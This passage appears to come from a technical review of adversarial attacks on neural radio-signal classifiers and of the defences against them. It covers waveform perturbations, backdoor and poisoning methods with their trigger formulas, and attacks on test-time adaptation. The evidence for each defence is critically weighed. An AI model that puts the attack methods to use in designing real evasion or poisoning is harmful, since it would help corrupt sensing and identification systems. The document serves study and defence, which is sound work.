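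Their main attack changed each pixel by at most 10, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It always fooled the network it was designed on, and it fooled four other networks a little over 60% of the time on average. But there were only three classes, so if they were equally common, a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong 66.7% of the time. Many of the individual results behind that average are within a percentage point of this figure. The attack may often have made the network give every signal the same label, in which case a radar that really used that waveform would still be identified correctly.

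A spectrogram discards phase, so a radar can't transmit an altered one directly. Ma and colleagues solved this with a second method, which changes the complex numbers used to compute the spectrogram and then converts them back into a signal. It succeeded against the other networks 20% to 67% of the time. However, they started from the noisy received signal and assumed that the transmitter knew the channel. They judged concealment by how little the signal and its spectrogram changed, and didn't test whether the radar could still detect a target or whether its amplifier could reproduce the waveform.

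Xing and colleagues did check the output of a matched filter, but for a jammer. The jammer sends false echoes, perturbed so that the radar's classifier misidentifies the type of jamming. They report that the perturbation did not lower the highest false peak, and that it raised the surrounding noise little enough that a detector that adjusts its threshold to that noise could still detect the peak.

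That is the right kind of test, but the perturbation was too weak to make it a hard one. Under their limit of 0.05 per value, a perturbation of a signal with a constant amplitude of 1 would have at most 0.5% of the signal's power. Even if all of it reduced the peak, the loss would be about 0.6 dB. A jammer also only needs convincing false targets, whereas a radar needs low sidelobes to find real ones.

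In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (2026), a radar adjusts its pulse parameters within fixed ranges to mislead a jammer that has learned to choose its jamming from what it observes. The paper reports that this improved the radar's detection of targets under jamming. Detection performance is a more direct test of whether the radar still works than the height of a filter peak. To design the attack, the radar trains a surrogate model on examples of the jammer's behaviour, which a passive collector would not provide.

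A radar can also try to avoid detection altogether. In *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning*, Ziemann and Metzler (2024) trained a generator to produce pulses that resemble the communications signals around them. The background signals came from RadioML 2018.01A, and the ordinary radar pulses used for comparison came from a U.S. Air Force dataset of simulated waveforms. A detector network set to a 1% false-alarm rate found 19.5% of the generated pulses, compared with more than 95% of the pulses of nearly every ordinary type.

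This study checked the radar's performance most thoroughly. Part of the training penalised poor values of the ambiguity function, which gives the matched filter's response when the echo's delay and Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by a target's motion) differ from those the filter expects:

$$\hat{A}(\tau, F_D) = \int s(t)\, e^{j2\pi F_D t}\, s^*(t-\tau)\, dt$$

An ideal pulse has a single sharp peak where both errors, $\tau$ and $F_D$, are zero. Ziemann and Metzler measured the width of the peak, the highest sidelobe and the total response at wrong Doppler shifts. The generated pulses were comparable to or better than ordinary ones. A stronger penalty improved them further but made them easier to detect.

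Some of the improvement in resolution probably came from extra bandwidth. Against weak background signals, the generated pulses occupied 43% of the sampled band on average, compared with 4% for ordinary pulses. In some of those conditions, plain white noise was harder to detect than the generated pulses. The training doesn't require the pulses to have constant amplitude, so a radar with a saturated amplifier couldn't transmit them accurately.

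The disguise became less effective when the detector was trained on more examples of it. In a separate comparison, the detection rate rose from 24% to 70% with ten times as many generated pulses in the training data, and to 81% with a hundred times as many. A collector would first have to obtain and label those pulses, which is difficult if it misses most of them.

Regular timing could reveal the radar sooner. Ziemann and Metzler tested single pulses, each in a 2.4-microsecond recording. Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, and the collector tries that interval and lines up 100 of them. If detections are independent, the 2.4-microsecond slot containing the radar's pulses would have about 20 detections, while every other slot would have about one false alarm. The radar would also have to vary its timing to stay hidden.

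## Can emissions corrupt what the classifier learns?

A collector can train its classifier to recognise disguised signals by adding more examples of them, but it usually has to record those examples from the emitters it wants to identify. An emitter's operator who knows this can transmit signals meant to corrupt the training. Experiments show that bad training data can cause serious errors in a radio classifier, but in most of these experiments the attacker also changes labels or training files, which an operator can't do by transmitting.

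### Why collectors train on intercepted signals

A collector can generate examples of a publicly defined modulation in its own laboratory. To get examples of a foreign radar's signal or one particular radio's fingerprint, it normally has to intercept them. Field recordings also help with ordinary modulations, because networks lose accuracy when the channel differs from the one in their training data. *ADA*, by Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues, considers this loss of accuracy the main obstacle to using neural networks in tactical radio systems. Other security systems also learn from data that an attacker can influence. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, counts that traffic as part of what an attacker can target.

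Poisoning means putting bad examples into the training data so that the classifier learns a wrong rule. A backdoor is a hidden rule, usually planted by poisoning. The classifier works normally until a signal contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers can also exploit test-time adaptation, because a classifier that adjusts itself to incoming signals can adjust to misleading ones. Evasion, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged.

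### Backdoors that depend on false labels

A training example consists of a recording $x$ and its label $y$. To plant a typical backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger $t$ to some of the recordings and changes their labels:

$$(x,\; y) \;\rightarrow\; (x + t,\; y_{\text{target}})$$

These examples have the trigger in common, so the network learns to associate it with the target label. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, calls this a dirty-label attack, or a clean-label attack if the attacker leaves the labels correct. The attack's success rate is the share of triggered signals that activate the backdoor. The attacker also wants accuracy on ordinary signals to stay the same, since a drop could reveal the attack.

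An early radio backdoor used a phase shift as the trigger. In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), Davaslioglu and Sagduyu rotated some 16-QAM recordings by a fixed angle, relabelled them as 8-PSK and trained a network to tell the two modulations apart. When they poisoned 10% of the examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every SNR. The trigger would probably work less well against a real collector, because an unsynchronised receiver already records each signal with an unknown rotation.

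*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026; first presented in 2025) uses amplifier distortion instead. In its simulation of OFDM signals with 11 modulations, the attacker finds samples within 10% of the amplifier's limit and pushes them just past it. The amplifier clips these samples, which spreads distortion across the signal's many carriers. The result resembles the distortion from ordinary hardware.

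At an SNR of 8 dB, poisoning 5% of the OFDM symbols gave the attack a success rate of about 95%. Two earlier attacks needed to poison 12% and 15%. Success stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB, and accuracy on ordinary signals stayed within about 2% of normal. To activate the backdoor, the attacker predicts the amplifier's distortion with a separate network and transmits it at the same time as the signal. If the distortion comes from a second transmitter, it would face the same phase and timing problems as a cover attack.

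Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, then looked for the best place to put a trigger. They used SHAP, a method for explaining which parts of an input affect a network's answer. They divided each 640-sample symbol into windows of 32 or 64 samples, and replaced random selections of windows with pieces of other signals. The importance of window $l$ is the average change in the network's score for the target label when that window is present:

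$$\phi_l = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{v=1}^{100}\big[f(s_{v,\,\text{with } l}) - f(s_{v,\,\text{without } l})\big]$$

The trigger goes into the window with the highest average importance. Its shape combines $\mu$, the median of that window in target-class signals, with $p$, the direction in which those windows vary most:

$$t = \alpha\,\frac{\lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)p}{\lVert \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)p \rVert_2}$$

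Here $\lambda$ sets the mixture and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Against a convolutional network, the attack's success rate rose from 68.7% at −16 dB to 80.3% at 16 dB. Two earlier attacks reached 22.7% and 41.4% at −16 dB, but one of them matched this attack at 16 dB. Choosing the position therefore helped mainly with noisy signals. Results were similar for a recurrent network and a fully connected network.

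The paper gives the poisoned share as about 4%. This is the trigger's share of the samples in a symbol, not the share of training examples poisoned, so it isn't comparable with the 5% in the amplifier study. The paper describes the attack as black-box, meaning the attacker has access only to the training data. But calculating $\phi_l$ requires a network's scores, so the attacker would have to query the target or train a surrogate.

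Both papers call their attacks physical because the attacker creates the trigger before transmission. In both, the attacker also relabels the poisoned examples. An attacker who only transmits distorted 16-QAM can't make an honest analyst label it BPSK.

### Checking labels and looking inside the network

A collector can check for false labels by getting a second label from an independent source. The collector could demodulate each recording according to its label and discard any whose symbols don't form a sensible pattern. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) argue that hand-designed statistics would easily catch the phase-shift attack, because rotating a 16-QAM signal doesn't make its fourth-order cumulants look like those of 8-PSK. They don't report a detection rate for this check.

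Other defences look for signs of a backdoor in the network's behaviour. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes signals towards it, and flags the label if that pattern is unusually small. STRIP disturbs an incoming signal in random ways and raises an alarm if the network keeps giving the same label. Activation clustering checks whether the network's internal activations for examples with the same label form two separate groups.

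All three defences failed in the amplifier study. Neural Cleanse gave every label a score between 0.92 and 1.13, well below its alarm threshold of 2. However, Salmi and Bogucka applied activation clustering to test signals, so they didn't show whether it could clean a training set. The defences also failed against the explainable trigger, where clustering detected about 8%. The second paper reports exactly the same range of Neural Cleanse scores for a different trigger, so it is safer not to count the two results as independent evidence.

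Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had better results with a form of clustering, which separated clean and poisoned signals with more than 98% accuracy when they had poisoned only 80 samples. But they trained the final detector on examples already labeled clean or poisoned, which a collector wouldn't have for an unknown attack. They also tried randomly rotating the training signals to make the network ignore the trigger. At 10 dB, this reduced accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, or to 37% when they rotated incoming signals too.

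### Backdoors with correct labels

Independent labels don't help if the attacker leaves the labels correct. Huang, Liu and Wang planted a backdoor that makes 8-PSK pass for BPSK using only genuine BPSK examples. They added a small perturbation $p$ to each one, chosen to make its internal features in the network match those of an 8-PSK signal with the trigger:

$$\min_p \;\big\lVert f(x_{\text{BPSK}}+p) - f(x_{\text{8-PSK}}+t)\big\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |p_i|\le\delta$$

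Here $f$ gives the network's internal features. An analyst and the older statistical methods would still label the poisoned signal as BPSK. During training, however, the network learns to label signals with features like those of triggered 8-PSK as BPSK. With a trigger covering 40 of the 128 samples, the attack succeeded almost every time at all SNRs tested.

This attack required a lot of access. The attacker knew the network's features, could add examples to an open dataset, and poisoned 40% of the BPSK class. The researchers changed each value by at most 0.0001, and they made the changes in stored recordings. If an emitter transmitted the changes instead, noise at the collector would probably swamp them.

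Activation clustering detected this attack because the poisoned BPSK examples formed their own group. Detection was reliable when the trigger was large enough for the attack to work well. Because detection depends on the trigger, a collector can't assume that a training set with no visible groups is clean.

Clean-label attacks may not always need access to a network. *Checkerboard* (2026) achieved a success rate above 83% on one image dataset with a pattern calculated from a fixed formula, without training a surrogate. Even if nobody repeats that exact result on radio, it removes one reason to think an emitter's operator couldn't design such a trigger.

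A collector can also inherit a backdoor by building on someone else's model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, retrained clean models so that eight short noise patterns each produced a preset internal output. An attacker would then publish the altered model as an improved version. Fingerprint classifiers built on these models assigned signals containing one of the patterns to the wrong device 73–99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary signals usually dropped by less than 1%, if at all. Retraining part of the model on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor. A collector that trains its own model from scratch avoids this route of attack but needs more computing power.

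| Backdoor | Does the attacker need false labels? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase shift | Yes | A way to alter the training data |
| Amplifier distortion | Yes | Distorted signals in the training data |
| Explainable trigger | Yes | The training data and a network's scores |
| Matched internal features | No | The network's features and a place in the training data |
| Altered pre-trained model | No | A collector that builds on that model |

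### What an emitter can do by transmitting

An emitter could try a clean-label backdoor without access to the collector's files. It would send genuine BPSK with a small, consistent oddity until the collector had recorded and correctly labelled many examples, then add the same oddity to 16-QAM. This is an inference from the clean-label studies, none of which tested the attack on a collector that recorded and labelled the signals itself.

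The attacker's main difficulty is supplying enough examples. A single emitter is unlikely to provide 40% of a collector's BPSK recordings, but it might provide most examples of a rare waveform, and it provides every example of its own fingerprint. An operator could add false imperfections to the signal while the collector builds its library entry, then remove them later. The collector would label the device correctly but learn the wrong fingerprint. The deception would be harder to sustain if the collector recorded the device over a longer period and confirmed its identity from its location or decoded messages.

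An experiment on a different kind of classifier shows that emissions alone can corrupt training. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated a radio that measures the power in a channel at the start of each time slot and transmits if its network predicts that the channel is idle. The radio sometimes retrains on new measurements, which are correctly labeled by whether another user was transmitting. The attacker sends short signals during these measurements, so the network learns from idle slots that appear busy.

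The damage remained after the attacker stopped, even though the attacker never directly altered a label or a file. The retrained radio attempted to transmit in 31.6% of slots, up from 19.6%, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 97% to 61%. Its throughput fell from 98.96% to 87.27% of what a perfect detector would have achieved.

That attacker relied on feedback that a passive collector wouldn't give. It learned when to transmit by listening for acknowledgements, and it inferred the retraining schedule from changes in the radio's behaviour. An emitter facing a passive collector would have to keep sending misleading signals without knowing whether the collector had used any of them. A passive collector also couldn't use the study's defence, in which the radio deliberately makes some wrong transmissions to confuse the attacker.

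Attackers may find it easiest to corrupt a classifier through unlabelled recordings. Collectors can record far more than analysts can label, so they have reason to use semi-supervised learning, in which a network predicts labels for unlabelled examples and then trains on those predictions. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed that an attacker controlling just 0.1% of the unlabelled examples could make chosen inputs receive any desired label. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, planted backdoors through unlabelled examples with an average success rate as high as 96.9%.

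Neither study used radio signals, but the approach removes the emitter's biggest obstacle, which is getting a false label into the training data. If a disguised 16-QAM signal fools the current classifier, the classifier's wrong output becomes the signal's label in the next round of training.

Having people review every example would stop much of this, but it would cancel the benefit of using unlabelled data, as the 2021 paper points out. Letting the model choose which examples people label wouldn't fully solve the problem, because *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label backdoors to that arrangement. Trial demodulation looks more practical for checking modulation labels because software can do it. *WAPP* evaluates a similar idea for web traffic, filtering out untrusted observations before the firewall learns from them. These radio studies don't test either kind of filter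 against an emitter trying to evade it.

### Classifiers that adapt as they listen

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to the current channel without labels. One common method recalculates the averages that the network uses to scale its internal values:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{v-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

The average $\mu_B$ and spread $\sigma_B$ come from all the signals in the current batch. If an attacker raises a value by 5 in a fifth of the signals, the average rises by 1, which also shifts the scaled value of every other signal. Some methods also adjust the network to make its answers more confident. This helps when most answers are right, but it can reinforce wrong ones.

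Rifat and colleagues designed an attack that makes a network worse at classifying signals the attacker hasn't changed. It alters some signals so that the network's internal features for the others move towards a common centre, where modulations are harder to tell apart. It also makes the network classify the altered signals with high confidence, because some adaptation methods discard signals with uncertain classifications.

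Tests of the attack used the RadioML 2018.01A dataset, two convolutional networks and three adaptation methods. The networks were trained at an SNR of 10 dB, then adapted at other SNRs in batches of 64 signals. The attacker altered 20% of each batch. Accuracy on the unaltered signals was up to 20.3% lower than under an earlier attack from image research. This figure compares the two attacks and doesn't measure the drop from normal accuracy.

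The harm depended strongly on how much of the batch the attacker controlled. With 10% of the signals altered, the most vulnerable method, TENT, did 9.23% worse than a network that didn't adapt. At 40%, all three methods did no better than random guessing. But with only 25 steps of calculation instead of the usual 100, a network that adapted could still do better than one that didn't.

The attacker in the experiment knew the network's parameters before adaptation and could read the other signals in the batch, perhaps through an insider. An outside emitter has neither advantage. It could fill part of a batch by transmitting often, but it would have to guess which signals the collector groups together, and its perturbations would have to still work after passing through the channel. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adaptation creates a weakness than that an outside emitter can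 exploit it.

These results support limiting how many signals in a batch can come from one source, although Rifat and colleagues didn't test such a limit. A collector could also run an unadapted copy of the network alongside the adapted one and hold back an update when the two disagree too often. A sudden change in the channel would cause disagreement too, so this check would sometimes block the updates the collector needs most.

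Mistakes last longer when the collector stores examples for future training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of network security, points out that a model which replays stored examples at each update will also replay any mislabelled ones, so the damage accumulates. To undo it, a collector needs earlier versions of the model and a log of the recordings used in each update. It can then remove the suspect examples and retrain from a version that predates them.

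## How well can the collector defend its classifiers?

A collector can make its classifiers harder to fool, but no published defence fully restores normal accuracy under attack, and several cause more mistakes on ordinary signals. Some of the most impressive results come from tests in which the attacker did not take the defence into account.

### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

Researchers usually test a defence by running a standard attack, such as PGD, with and without it. Suppose the defence is some processing $d$ that the collector applies before the classifier $f$. An attacker that doesn't know about it looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the first of these losses, while an adaptive attacker, which designs its attack with the defence in mind, raises the second:

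$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad\qquad L\big(f(d(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

A defence can appear much stronger than it is. Suppose the collector rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a value normally leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding is zero. PGD then has no direction in which to change the input, and the defence appears perfect. But an attacker can skip the rounding when computing the gradient, then move every value by 0.1 in the direction the gradient gives. Each rounded value moves by exactly one step, so the attack works as well as it would without the rounding.

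Other defences give some protection, but less than tests suggest when the attack was designed without the defence in mind. For example, a filter in front of the simple classifier used earlier might remove three quarters of the 256 directions in which a recording can vary. The classifier is equally sensitive to all of them, so a perturbation designed without the filter keeps 25% of its effect. An attacker that knows about the filter can put all its power into the remaining quarter and keep 50%. Restoring the full effect takes 12 dB more power for the unaware attacker but only 6 dB more for the aware one, so a test using the unaware attacker would overstate the protection by 6 dB.

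Tests with fixed attacks have some value, because an emitter may well not know which defence a secretive collector uses. But these tests measure the benefit of secrecy together with the benefit of the defence, and the collector can't tell when the secret has leaked.

A certified defence doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on mistimed perturbations came up earlier, describe a common version called random smoothing, which adds noise to the input and uses statistics to guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. The guarantee is expensive for radio. If the collector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the same label, the standard formula guarantees that label against any perturbation of length up to

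$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $p$ at 84%, $R$ equals $\sigma$. The perturbation's energy can then be at most $\sigma^2$, while the noise on 256 values has an energy of $256\sigma^2$, or 24 dB more. To guarantee the label at an SPR of 20 dB, the collector would have to add noise 4 dB stronger than the signal itself.

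### Training on perturbed signals

Adversarial training teaches a network with perturbed signals that carry the correct labels. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, applied it to modulation classifiers. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that do best when every one of the $N$ training signals has the worst perturbation allowed:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(\theta, x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

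The attacker seeks the inner maximum and the collector the outer minimum. For each training signal, the software computes a perturbation with PGD, measures the loss on the perturbed signal and adjusts the network to reduce that loss. Because the network keeps changing, the software has to recompute the perturbations on every pass through the data, which makes training slow.

The main test used RadioML 2018.01A, with 24 modulations and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. The attacker had full access to the hardened network and used 20 PGD steps, so the attack took the defence into account. At an SPR of 20 dB, hardening raised the accuracy under attack of a network with a modern residual design from 17.7% to 32.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed signals from 60.8% to 36.1%.

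That is a poor trade unless attacks are common. If all wrong labels are equally harmful, the hardened network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 63% of signals carry such a perturbation. A smaller convolutional network improved more under attack, from 5.1% to 25.1%, and lost only 8 percentage points on clean signals, so its break-even point is about 29%. But it was less accurate than the larger network under attack, and once both were hardened, it was only about 1 percentage point more accurate on clean signals.

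Training against stronger perturbations didn't reliably help. When Maroto and colleagues trained at an SPR of 15 dB instead of 20 dB, the smaller network resisted 15 dB attacks better, but the larger one did slightly worse on both attacked and clean signals. They therefore recommend tuning the perturbation strength for each network.

They also repeated the attack with channel noise added after the perturbation, at an SNR of 20 dB. The noise raised the larger undefended network's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1% but the hardened network's only from 32.5% to 32.8%. Channel noise therefore already gives the collector some of the protection that hardening provides.

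Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because no training can teach a network to distinguish signals that really have become alike. In a separate test on the 11 modulations of RML2016.10A, the hardened network could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM, even without an attack. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to turn one into the other. At an SPR of 20 dB, the perturbation's amplitude averages a tenth of the signal's. In a 64-QAM signal at unit power, a point is only about 0.15 from the boundary with its neighbour.

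Hardening changed what the network responds to. Perturbations were designed to make a QPSK signal look more like BPSK, first for an ordinary network and then for a hardened one. The perturbation for the hardened network visibly moved the symbols towards the two BPSK points, as an attack on a likelihood test would. The ordinary network mislabelled the signal after a smaller shift, while the hardened one still labelled it correctly.

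Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller reported a small test of adversarial training in 2019, before Maroto and colleagues published what they call the first defence for modulation classifiers. The 2019 network distinguished only four modulations. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under FGSM from 48% to 77%. Accuracy on clean signals didn't fall, probably because the task was easier. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller didn't test the hardened network with a multi-step attack.

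A network trained at one perturbation strength may do badly at others. Zhang and colleagues therefore train several classifiers, each on perturbations of a different strength, and a separate network that estimates the strength of any perturbation in a recording. The estimate determines which classifier labels the signal. They report accuracy 30–50% higher than with conventional adversarial training, and improvements even when the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender.

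The estimator makes sense because a collector shouldn't have to treat every signal as if it were under attack, but it also gives the attacker a second target. If the estimator mistook a strong perturbation for a weak one, it would send the signal to the wrong classifier. The most demanding test would therefore compute the perturbation through the estimator and all the classifiers together.

### Training on more varied signals

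A collector can also make its classifier more robust without generating any attacks. Hameed and colleagues first trained a separate network for each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They then trained one network on all 21 SNRs from −20 to 20 dB, which gave it about 20 times as much data as each separate network. In a second version, they used curriculum learning, which starts with the clearest signals and gradually adds noisier ones.

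With curriculum learning, the network identified more than 60% of signals correctly under an idealised attack that edits the received signal directly. The separately trained network had identified only 33% correctly at 20 dB under a weaker attack that a transmitter could carry out. Accuracy on clean signals rose from just under 90% to about 95% with the larger dataset alone. The network trained on the same data in random order was less robust.

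These perturbations caused about as many bit errors at the intended receiver as the earlier ones, so they were not simply weaker. But the emitter could still respond by increasing their power. At the original code rate of 2/3, this reduced the collector's accuracy again but caused many more bit errors in 64-QAM. With a rate-1/2 code, the emitter could fool the improved classifier without a large bit error rate. The defence therefore made the attack harder, in this case by making the emitter give up about a quarter of its data rate.

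More varied data seems the obvious first step for a collector, because it can improve a classifier whether or not anyone attacks it. However, the decision tree based on hand-designed features hardly improved with the larger dataset.

### Cleaning or compressing the input

Another approach is to remove the perturbation before classification. Liu and colleagues train a denoising network on mixtures of a clean signal $x$ and random noise $\varepsilon$:

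$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

The network learns to predict $x$ from the mixture and $t$, which is 1 for a clean signal and 0 for pure noise. When a signal arrives, the collector passes it through the network once, with $t$ fixed in advance. A lower $t$ corresponds to more noise, so the network changes the signal more. Training involves no attacks and took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

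They tested the denoiser on the 10 dB signals of RadioML 2018.01A with $t$ at 0.85. Accuracy was 70% on clean signals and between 37% and 42% under PGD, depending on the attack's strength. Choosing $t$ is a compromise between accuracy on clean signals and accuracy under attack. At 0.9, accuracy was 80% on clean signals but 38% under the weakest PGD attack. At 0.7, the denoiser damaged clean signals so much that the classifier labeled only 38% of them correctly.

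Liu and colleagues compare their denoiser with adversarial training rather than with an undefended classifier. The denoiser did about 10% better on clean signals in relative terms, and at least 21% better under PGD. Its advantage was larger against attacks that the adversarial training hadn't included. Against DeepFool with five steps, the denoiser reached 60% accuracy and adversarial training reached 30%.

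But they don't say whether the attacks took the denoiser into account, and some results suggest that they didn't. AutoAttack combines four methods, including an improved form of PGD, so it should normally do at least as much damage as PGD alone. With the denoiser in place, it did less, with accuracy at 47% under AutoAttack and 42% under PGD at the same strength. This could happen if the attacks targeted only the classifier behind the denoiser. DeepFool would then stop as soon as it had fooled that classifier, leaving a tiny perturbation that is easy to remove. In that case, the 60% figure is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an emitter that has its own copy of the denoiser.

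Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic compress the signal heavily. Their network divides its internal representation of a recording into 64 pieces and replaces each with one of 128 learned patterns, called codewords. A 7-bit number identifies each codeword, so the recording shrinks from 65,536 bits to 448. The researchers expect this compression to keep the signal's main features and remove most small perturbations.

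They built two versions, one that reconstructs the signal from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier, and one that classifies the codewords directly. On the six waveforms described earlier, the direct version stayed about 90% accurate under the white-box PGD attack that had reduced an undefended network to about 33%. Its clean accuracy was 99.47% instead of 100%. The reconstructing version was over 95% accurate under attack, while a similar network without codewords reached 54%.

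The result for the direct version is stronger evidence, because the attack targeted that network itself, whereas the attack on the reconstructing version appears to have targeted only the classifier behind it. Even the direct version needs a harder test. Choosing a codeword has the same problem as rounding, because a small change usually doesn't alter the choice, and the network also chooses partly at random. An attacker could replace the choice with the smooth approximation that the designers used in training, and average the gradient over many random choices. If accuracy stayed near 90% under that attack, the direct version would be the most promising of these defences, at least for waveforms as distinct as these six.

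### Refusing to give a label

A classifier that can reject a signal isn't forced to give it a wrong label. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) pass the features from a network's last layer to a second classifier, which scores each modulation. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal. They observed that the effect of an adversarial perturbation grows from layer to layer much more than that of random noise of the same power, which makes the last layer a good place to detect it.

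They also added random noise to the training signals and softened the labels, so that with 11 modulations the correct one counts as about 91% certain instead of 100%. By their linear estimate, these changes increased the average perturbation needed to change the classifier's output by 48%, equivalent to about 3.4 dB more power.

The attack in their test was adaptive. It had to produce a wrong label and also keep the score above the rejection threshold. The test used RML2016.10A signals at an SNR of 10 dB, with these results:

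| Modulation | Undefended, SPR 20 dB (%) | With rejection, SPR 20 dB (%) | Undefended, SPR 10 dB (%) | With rejection, SPR 10 dB (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 8-PSK | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| 64-QAM | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| GFSK | 74.5 | 89.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |

Rejection helped a lot against weak perturbations, but it hardly protected the phase-shift modulations against stronger ones. The attack took only one step in each direction it tried, so a multi-step attack that also respected the threshold would probably do better.

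The percentages count a rejected signal as a success for the collector. That is reasonable if the emitter's operator wants the signal to pass for something else, but an operator who only wants to hide the modulation may be content with a result of "unknown". The system also rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

The main results under attack show how differently researchers tested these defences, so the figures can't serve as a ranking:

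| Defence | Accuracy under attack, before and after (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) | Did the attack account for the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Maroto and colleagues) | 17.7 → 32.5 | 60.8 → 36.1 | Yes |
| Curriculum learning (Hameed and colleagues) | 33 or less → over 60 | Under 90 → about 95 or more | Yes, using the new network |
| Denoising (Liu and colleagues) | Not given → 42.3 | Not given → 70.0 | Probably not |
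| Codewords, direct (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic) | 33 → 90 | 100 → 99.5 | Yes, but perhaps not fully |
| Rejection, 8-PSK (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues) | 1.2 → 54.4 | 10% of correct labels lost | Yes, in a single step |

### Looking for signs of an attack

A detector doesn't change the classifier and only warns that a signal may carry a perturbation. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller based one on the peak-to-average power ratio, the highest power in a recording divided by its average power. Distance weakens the peaks and the average equally, so transmission changes the ratio less than it changes the amplitude. Each modulation has a typical range of ratios. If the classifier labels a signal "BPSK" but the ratios don't fit BPSK, the collector should look more closely.

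They compared a group of perturbed recordings with a group of clean ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_1(v)$ and $F_2(v)$ are the shares of each group with a ratio below $v$, the test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_v \,\lvert F_1(v) - F_2(v)\rvert$$

It then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups didn't really differ. With 50 FGSM-perturbed recordings, the p-value was below 0.001 for BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK, but 0.24 for 16-QAM, which is no evidence of an attack. With 200 recordings, the p-value for 16-QAM dropped to 0.014.

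Comparing two groups of 50 unperturbed BPSK recordings gave a p-value of 0.0044, so a collector with an alarm threshold of 0.01 would have raised a false alarm. Each figure comes from a single random draw, which isn't enough to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

A second test used the classifier's confidence, which usually falls almost entirely on one label for a clean signal but often spreads over several for a perturbed one. This test separated clean from perturbed signals more clearly than the first, even for 16-QAM. But Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller warn that a change in the channel could also spread the confidence.

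Testing recordings in groups suits a long transmission from one emitter, because 50 recordings of 1,024 samples last only 51 milliseconds at a million samples a second. It suits mixed traffic less well, because if only one recording in ten carries a perturbation, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size and the collector needs roughly a hundred times as many recordings to detect it. The attacks also weren't designed to evade either test. An emitter could add the peak-to-average ratio to its objective, much as Hameed and colleagues added the bit error rate.

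Very strong perturbations may be easier to find by other means. Zhang and colleagues cite an interference detector that could find an unwanted signal 10 dB below the wanted one, and they treat perturbations with an SPR above 10 dB as hidden from it. Many of the attacks described earlier use perturbations that weak.

### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 signal in 1,000 carries a perturbation, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of clean signals. Among 100,000 signals, 100 are perturbed and the detector catches 95. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the 99,900 clean signals. The share of alarms that are right is

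$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

An analyst would have to check about 54 alarms to find one real attack. The false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

The collector can improve these odds in two ways. It can apply the detector only where an attack is likely. If 1 signal in 10 carries a perturbation, 68% of alarms are right. It can also run a second, independent test on every signal the first one flags. If both tests have the same error rates, about 27% of the remaining alarms are right even when only 1 signal in 1,000 carries a perturbation, although the two tests together catch only 90% of attacks. The second test has to measure something different, because two networks trained on the same recordings would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

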